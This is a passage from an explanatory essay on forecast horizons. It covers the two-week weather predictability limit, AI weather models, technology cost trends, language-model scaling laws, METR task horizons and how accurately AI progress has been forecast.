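The evidence for the limit comes mostly from simulations. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) judged in *The real butterfly effect* that simulations and past forecasts support the limit. They also judged that the effect is intermittent and that forecasters can tell in advance when it is likely to matter. Lorenz's 1969 model is weaker evidence. Critics object mainly that it uses the equations of a two-dimensional fluid, as *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes.

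### Where the two weeks came from

The best-known figure for the limit, two weeks, is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. It comes from the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966), the work of a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. The panel ran early computer models of the atmosphere twice, adding a small disturbance the second time, and measured how fast the runs separated. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* gives a participant's account of one such test, in which the disturbed run had entirely different storms after three or four simulated weeks.

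*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the limit on weather forecasts to a panel's extrapolation from one model. Errors in that model, which the panel considered the most realistic, doubled every five days, a rate at which an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The panel concluded that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. Errors in another model doubled every six or seven days. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" in 1969 and was somewhat reluctant to name a maximum without adding a safety factor. The paper compares the two-week figure to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computing power, because both are reasonable extrapolations from limited observations rather than fundamental physics.

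The two-week limit also applies only to certain quantities. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), it traditionally refers to large-scale pressure patterns about five kilometres up. The limit is one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one to two days for local rainfall.

Different assumptions can give a very different ceiling. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes an estimate by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth that makes no assumption about how small errors grow. They reason that sunlight brings unpredictable quantum noise into the atmosphere, and that no information about today's weather can survive once incoming sunlight has replaced all the atmosphere's energy, which takes about 129 days. This figure is an upper bound, so it is consistent with a limit of two weeks, but also with a much longer one.

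### A challenge from AI weather models

AI models now forecast the weather about as well as physics-based models, or better, with a tiny fraction of the computation. They learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one time step to the next. Because the models are neural networks, researchers can also run the calculation backwards to find which change in the starting conditions would have improved a forecast.

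In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026, first released in 2025) did this with a model called GraphCast. For each starting date in 2020, they made a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the period they were trying to match. The final corrections were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere.

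With the corrected starting conditions, the mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in each of the 732 cases. Vonich and Hakim also fitted 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather, and found statistically significant skill to 33 days and practically useful skill to 27.5. They argue that if Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, no starting conditions should have produced this much skill. They suggest that errors at small scales may affect the large scales only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already argued that errors at large scales may often limit forecasts more than errors at the smallest scales do.

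Vonich and Hakim needed the next month's weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. They present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist and say that finding them in real time is an unsolved problem. Scoring a forecast on the same days it was fitted to also makes it look better than it is. However, two details suggest that fitting doesn't fully explain the result. Vonich and Hakim could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as they were trying to match, although this is less impressive than it sounds because weather is so similar at neighbouring places and hours. And the forecasts they fitted to 14 days kept some advantage until nearly day 30.

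The researchers' changes to the starting conditions could have corrected errors in the measurements or compensated for errors in GraphCast. To find out which, they gave the same adjusted conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two snapshots that GraphCast starts from. But the difference also suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. Starting conditions that make one imperfect model follow the real weather for a month are not necessarily closer to the actual state of the atmosphere.

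Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, doubt that AI models can show how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable. They ran six AI models and a physics-based model from starting points that differed by amounts ranging from today's measurement uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. In the physics-based model, cutting the uncertainty to a tenth of today's level steadily extended the forecast horizon, but further cuts added less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

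None of the AI models behaved like this in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, the horizon kept growing as the initial differences shrank, as though the atmosphere had no limit. Others, including GraphCast, showed a limit, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of these, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor. Their experiments all started from a single date in June 2021, and nobody can check the physics-based model's behaviour, because that would take atmospheric measurements a thousand times more precise. Selz and Craig still trust the physics-based model more on this question. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found a similar problem in four newer AI models designed to represent uncertainty. Errors spread to larger scales as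 they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both the missing butterfly effect and the models' accuracy result from training on coarse-grained data, which leave out fine or fast detail. An AI model can learn the average influence of small eddies on large storms without representing the eddies themselves, so it avoids the rapid growth of errors in them.

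Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training 12 identical networks on different amounts of detail from a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the detail reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data. The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves in 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. The one-hour version has to take 24 steps to cover a day, so some of its loss may be accumulated model error. The simplified atmosphere is the cleaner test because the researchers could vary the amount of detail separately from the length of the step.

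If they are right, GraphCast describes a smoother system than the real atmosphere, and its 33 days may partly reflect that smoothness. Even so, the real atmosphere may still be predictable beyond two weeks. Physics-based models still support a limit of roughly two to three weeks for large-scale weather, but the question is open again sixty years after Charney's report.

Another supposed obstacle, a shortage of weather records, has held up less well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Neural networks learn a general rule that they can apply to days unlike any in the records, and using coarse data lets them avoid the fastest-growing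 errors. An argument that something is unpredictable may therefore apply to only one method of prediction.

### What remains predictable after the details are lost

Forecasters can also use coarse-graining when they choose what to predict. Next July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given July afternoon. In 1975 Lorenz asked whether a forecaster who can no longer predict daily weather might still predict whether next winter will be colder than normal. The answer depends on parts of the system that change slowly. If unusually warm seas persist for months and alter the typical weather above them, a forecaster can predict that typical weather for as long as the seas remain predictable. *Working Group I* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, gives El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, as the clearest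 example.

Lorenz expected even annual averages to have a forecast horizon, perhaps between two and ten years. How fast small errors grow in daily weather is a poor guide to how long such averages stay predictable.

Lorenz also distinguished predicting the climate from predicting how it would change if something else changed, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A forecaster can estimate the effect of doubling carbon dioxide without knowing the order in which storms will occur. The estimate becomes a forecast of the actual climate only if someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double.

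Some forecast horizons have causes other than chaos. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) points out that forecasts of processes on land are often limited by the outside conditions that drive them. River forecasts, for example, reach only about 10 to 14 days ahead because they depend on weather forecasts. AI forecasts may be limited in the same way, since a forecast of next year's models depends on forecasts of investment, chip supply and regulation.

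### Is AI development chaotic?

To apply the horizon formula to AI, a forecaster would need a value for λ, the rate at which small errors grow. Meteorologists estimate it by measuring how quickly two runs of a well-tested model diverge from almost the same starting point, or how quickly the weather diverged after two very similar days in the records. AI researchers have no well-tested equations for their industry, and its short history contains no two nearly identical years. Even the weather records were too short for Lorenz to find close matches.

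None of these studies measures an error-growth rate for a technology or a society. Without that rate, the formula can't give a forecast horizon for AI in months or years. The two-week limit on weather forecasts can't be used to estimate the horizon for AI either, because it comes from the physics of storms and clouds.

Small causes can have large effects even in systems that aren't chaotic. Early luck had lasting effects in Music Lab, as it does in Pólya's urn, but the urn's proportions settle down, so a forecast made after 100 draws stays fairly good indefinitely. In a chaotic system, a new measurement extends the forecast by the same limited time, no matter when the measurement is made. If competition between AI companies works like the urn, the eventual leader will be hard to predict at first and much easier later.

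Exponential growth is not chaos either. Suppose one country has 1% more computing power than another, and both double theirs every year. The absolute gap also doubles every year, but the percentage gap is still 1% after a decade. Chaos would require the percentage gap to keep growing. An uncertain growth rate also makes a trend forecast less accurate over time, but not because of chaos.

There are plausible arguments both that small differences in AI development grow and that they die out. One executive's decision can redirect billions of dollars, and one unexpected experimental result can change what a whole company works on. However, *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today responding to Palmer, argues that a real butterfly could never cause a tornado because friction between air molecules would damp such a tiny disturbance. Competition may also damp disturbances in AI. If one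 laboratory abandons a promising idea, another may try it a few months later, so the industry's progress changes less than either laboratory's.

Lorenz's stronger limit would also require uncertainty to grow faster for individual experiments than for companies, and faster for companies than for the industry. Errors would have to spread from each level to the next. If the delays between levels shrank as they do for storms, even complete access to every company's plans and results would extend the forecast only up to a fixed date. Nothing rules this out, but nobody has shown that the delays shrink this way or that the errors would spread despite competition.

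Even a chaotic AI industry could have predictable large-scale features. A forecaster might accurately predict the total computing power in use without being able to predict which laboratory will train the best model. The forecaster could also estimate how much AI systems would improve if companies doubled their computing power. As with carbon dioxide, that estimate would be a forecast of actual progress only if the forecaster could also predict whether companies will double it.

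## How far ahead can trends in AI be extrapolated?

Many forecasts of AI extend a line through past results. Such a forecast can go wrong even if AI development is not a chaotic system, because the slope of the line is only an estimate and new events keep pushing results away from it. Researchers have measured how quickly these errors grow for older technologies.

### Lessons from 53 technologies

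In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible year in each product's record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent figures at that point. This method, called hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts to check against the actual costs.

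The method treats the logarithm of a product's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is that year's random shock, whose standard deviation is K. Shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the forecaster continues the trend from the new price and doesn't expect prices to return to the old trend line.

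If the forecaster estimates μ by averaging m yearly changes and then looks τ years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from shocks that happen after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, since a mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. For a forecaster with six yearly changes to learn from, new shocks are therefore the larger source of error two years ahead, and misjudging the drift is the larger source ten years ahead.

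The real errors were larger. Their average square was about twice what the formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by letting a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, which turns the variance into

K²[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]/(1 + θ²).

They chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors. Estimates from the individual products averaged only about 0.25, though the series are too short to be certain of either figure.

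The table applies both formulas with m = 6 and K = 0.15, the value for solar panels. A typical error of 1.57 means that the real cost will be within a factor of 1.57 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | New shocks (τ) | Misjudged drift (τ²/m) | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.17 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
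| 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 2.17 | 2.76 |

These figures assume the forecaster knows K. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same six changes, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.7.

With independent shocks, a trend like this has no forecast horizon when compared with a guess of no change. That guess has an expected squared error of K²τ + μ²τ², and the trend's is smaller whenever μ² is greater than K²/m, however many years ahead the forecast is. Solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10% a year, meet this condition with only six yearly changes of data. But far enough ahead, the range of likely costs becomes too wide to be much use.

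Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to forecast the 2030 price, starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula also implies a middle estimate of about 15 cents and a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18.

These results are somewhat encouraging for forecasters, because using more past data reduced the errors, at least up to m = 16. Frequent, large structural breaks, meaning changes in the process behind a trend, would have made the older data misleading. But Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 products whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Someone looking at an AI trend today can't apply that filter, because they don't know whether the trend will still show progress later.

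Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If K is 0.8 times that rate, the correlated formula with m = 6 gives a five-year forecast a typical error of about three years' worth of progress. A milestone predicted for 2031 could easily arrive in 2028 or 2034.

Knowing what drives progress may not improve forecasts much. Producers' costs fall as they gain experience, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. When one kind of forecast was too optimistic, the other usually was too.

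### Scaling laws

AI researchers have a more exact relation, called a scaling law, between a language model's training loss and the resources that went into the model. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the formula

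loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, so it is a kind of irreducible error. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as much of both takes about 100 times the compute, or computing work, and gives 1.81.

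Such laws let a company use small, cheap models to estimate the loss an expensive one will reach. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Anyone outside these companies who wants a forecast for a particular year must first forecast how much compute the companies will buy.

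The law also assumes that developers keep using the same methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They measured performance by test scores, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Even a perfect scaling law for 2019's methods would not have predicted either gain. The models in the study were tiny by the standards of 2026, so the factors may not hold for large ones.

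### From loss to abilities

People mostly want to know whether an AI system will be able to do things like fix a program or run an experiment, and these abilities may not improve smoothly even if loss falls smoothly.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the system must get every step right, and its errors are independent. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the task 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the time. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. A small error in forecasting per-step reliability can therefore cause a large error in the predicted success rate. A forecaster who expects 97% reliability, give or take one percentage point, must allow for a success rate between 13% and 36%.

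This arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. Versions of the language model GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

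Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. For example, an answer with four of its five digits right earned nothing. With partial credit, the same models improved gradually. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

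An AI system's success rate on whole tasks can jump while its reliability on each step rises smoothly, and users often need the whole task done. Forecasters can extrapolate partial-credit scores, but to convert those scores into a success rate, they need to know how many steps the task has, whether errors cluster, and how often the system catches its own mistakes.

Later work has not found a general way to do this. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published results on 46 tasks and found predictable improvement in only 39% of them. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could turn a predictable task into an unpredictable one.

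Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Someone forecasting abilities from loss alone would have greatly underestimated the progress in those years.

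Extrapolation is hardest for tasks that AI systems cannot do at all. A system with 90% reliability on each step would probably record no successes, or one, on a test of 100 of the 50-step tasks, and the result would not show how close the system was to a 61% success rate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should estimate the difficulty of such tasks from first principles, using the human brain as a guide.

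Erdil supposes that finding learning methods as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the amount of compute AI developers have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations, with every tenfold range equally likely. A thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover three of the 15 to 19 tenfold ranges, giving a 16–20% chance of finding such methods by then. Erdil rounds this to 20%, then halves it to 10% in case the model is wrong. This method gives an estimate where a trend can't, but the estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption that every range is equally likely. Nobody can test the method against past data the way Farmer and Lafond tested their trends.

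### Breaks leave few warnings

A trend with plenty of data can still change direction. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues describe performance curves that follow one power law up to a certain scale and another beyond it. For a curve with one break, the loss at scale x is

a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the floor, b sets the overall size, d is the scale at which the break occurs, and f controls how gradual the break is. Well below d, the last bracket is nearly 1 and the curve looks like an ordinary power law with slope c₀. Well above d, the slope is c₀ + c₁.

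For a model at half the scale of the break, with c₁ = 0.5, a gradual break (f = 1) already puts the loss above the floor 18% below the old trend line, and a careful forecaster could see the curve bending. With a sharp break (f = 0.1), the difference is about 0.005%, far too small to detect among the ordinary variations between training runs. Caballero and colleagues concluded that forecasters need data from close to a sharp break, or from beyond it, to extrapolate past it.

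This ceiling applies only to forecasters who have past data on the trend but don't know why it is about to change.

### The break of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed for the first time the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

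On those lines, loss fell by less than 0.1 in the years before February and by up to 0.12 in the nine months after it. Anyone extending the old line would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 over those nine months. However, the new slope is estimated from only a few models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model whose loss was in the data.

The shape of the curve could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the curve. OpenAI also may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. That change came well before 2026, so it can't have caused the February break, but it could have distorted the earlier slope. If loss had really been falling by 0.05 a year before the break, the ratio would be about three instead of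 seven.

If the break is real, what a forecaster should do next depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had not been able to use before. In that case, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten. If instead AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the line could stay steep or become steeper. Nine months of data from one company isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

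The break also does not appear in two indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written-out reasoning, so equal improvements in loss need not bring equal gains in ability.

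Earlier breaks show how a single company can change the trend for a whole industry. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, after the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the leading company set the trend, so the industry's rate did not double twice. The second break may have been the same innovation arriving later at Anthropic. If so, it isn't separate evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

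### METR's task horizon

The best-known trend in AI abilities is METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. It has nothing to do with a forecast horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
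2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's task horizon.

GPT-5, for example, has a task horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it doesn't have an even chance on each task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

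METR originally estimated that the task horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth per year. It suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, says this was based on only six data points. With more recent models included, the doubling time was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. A forecast based on the longer record would have used a more stable estimate but underestimated the recent growth rate.

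The newer rate is uncertain too. *AGI Progress Journal* quotes METR's February 2026 estimate of a doubling time of 122.6 days since 2023, with a confidence interval from 99.6 to 149.1 days. METR corrected an error in its measurements the following month, so the exact figures matter less than how widely projections spread under such an interval. The task horizon would grow 5.5-fold to 13-fold in one year, 30-fold to 160-fold in two, and about 160-fold to 2,000-fold in three. These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the slope, and new shocks and breaks would widen them.

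*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a more formal test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures, including METR's, and used them to forecast later results, repeating this as each new result was added. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and earlier models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration.

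Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Those curves can give similar forecasts for months and then diverge enormously. One of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a fixed date. The backtests don't show which curve is best at long range because they compared forecasts only up to 12 months ahead. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because it assumes that reasoning models form a separate group, which no forecaster knew in 2023.

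The data can't rule out a slowdown either. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth stops.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast based on the trend. In January 2026, the longest measured task horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress had been faster, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

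We may never know whether the new estimate of 12 hours was right. Its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

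### When the ruler changes

Measurement errors can affect the level of a trend more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the task horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

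At a doubling time of about four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date of any milestone by about five months, whether the milestone is one year away or five. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further ahead the milestone is. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the longest tasks appear shorter than they are and could bias the estimated doubling time.

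The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress may come from systems moving through this easier range.

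*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data, covering 62 AI systems and the public evidence available on 12 August 2026. To predict task horizons from training compute, a forecaster needs both figures for the same systems, and only seven of the 62 had both. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all had compute estimates, but none had a METR task horizon.

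The seven data points are not a random sample, and they cluster in one period. A line through them can't show whether the tasks got longer because of more compute, better methods or better data. The missing figures aren't missing at random either, since secrecy varies by company and year.

Revising a test can also change the measured rate of progress. Among the seven systems with results on both the old and new versions of METR's tests, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that rate, a doubling time of seven months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, even though the systems were the same. Anyone who joined the two series without adjustment could mistake the effect of the new test for faster progress.

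Seven systems are too few to establish the conversion. Costa also compared six systems on two general-knowledge tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and got slopes from 0.98 to 1.98 depending on how the scores were transformed. Comparisons this small can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take an estimated 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

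Independent checks are also scarce. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single METR programme, so an error in its methods could affect most of the evidence. Costa chose the 62 systems and did not intend them as a full census, and companies may hold much better data privately. Forecasters should therefore include uncertainty about the measurements in their forecasts, but this doesn't mean they can't forecast AI.

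Even a stable test may measure the wrong thing. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic checks in a popular coding benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated task horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts ECI scores into task horizons. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the trend in real work may have a different slope, whereas a constant gap would only make the predicted dates later.

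### Which limits could better measurement remove?

Companies know how much compute they used, so they could fill many of the gaps in Costa's record now. They could also publish losses as they measure them. Outsiders learned in November about a break that happened in February, and earlier publication would have given them most of a year to adjust their forecasts.

But companies have reasons to keep such information secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Publishing that evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant.

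Evaluators can link two versions of a test properly by running enough systems on both. They can also write longer tasks, though this costs more when people must spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a human. But Cotra doubts that very long task horizons will mean much. A year-long project can often be split into shorter tasks and shared among a team, whereas debugging a program is hard to divide. If AI systems can split up long projects in the same way, the length of the longest task they can complete may stop being meaningful, however precisely evaluators measure it.

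More years of data would reduce the error from misestimating the drift. In Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, going from m = 6 to unlimited past data would lower the standard deviation from 5.2K to 3.2K at ten years, but only from 1.08K to K at one year. This assumes that the drift stays the same. After a break, the forecaster has to start again with a small m, and the data on OpenAI's steeper line cover less than one year.

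The remaining error comes from shocks after the forecast. Someone who knows only the past values of the series can't reduce it, but someone who knows more may be able to. If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's staff could have predicted the faster fall in loss months before it appeared in the data, because they knew which improvements were waiting for the next model. K therefore partly reflects what outsiders don't know, and disclosure could lower it for forecasts a few months ahead, though much less for forecasts ten years ahead.

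## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People who forecast AI can extend trend lines, but they can also read papers, question researchers and imagine what might break the trend. Their largest errors since 2016 have mostly been underestimates of AI progress, which could mean that they had a correctable bias and that their accuracy was well below any ceiling. But one unexpected advance tends to affect the answers to many AI questions, so a few such advances could also explain most of the misses.

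### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran this tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics, or superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

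| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but across the 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual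 figure was 0.01 million.

The experts were therefore more optimistic than the other group about both technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about their own field, as well as because they knew it well.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. It must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, so the overall comparison is a poor guide to AI questions.

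### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the scores on 30 June 2022. The record on MATH had been 6.9%, and forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

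The other two errors were smaller. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model recognises images altered to fool it.

The miss on MATH depended on when the results of a single model, Minerva, came out. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline. Had its results come out a day later, the forecasts would have been slightly too high. But timing doesn't entirely excuse the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid a respected group called Samotsvety to forecast the MATH record for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, the score AI had already reached in 2022.

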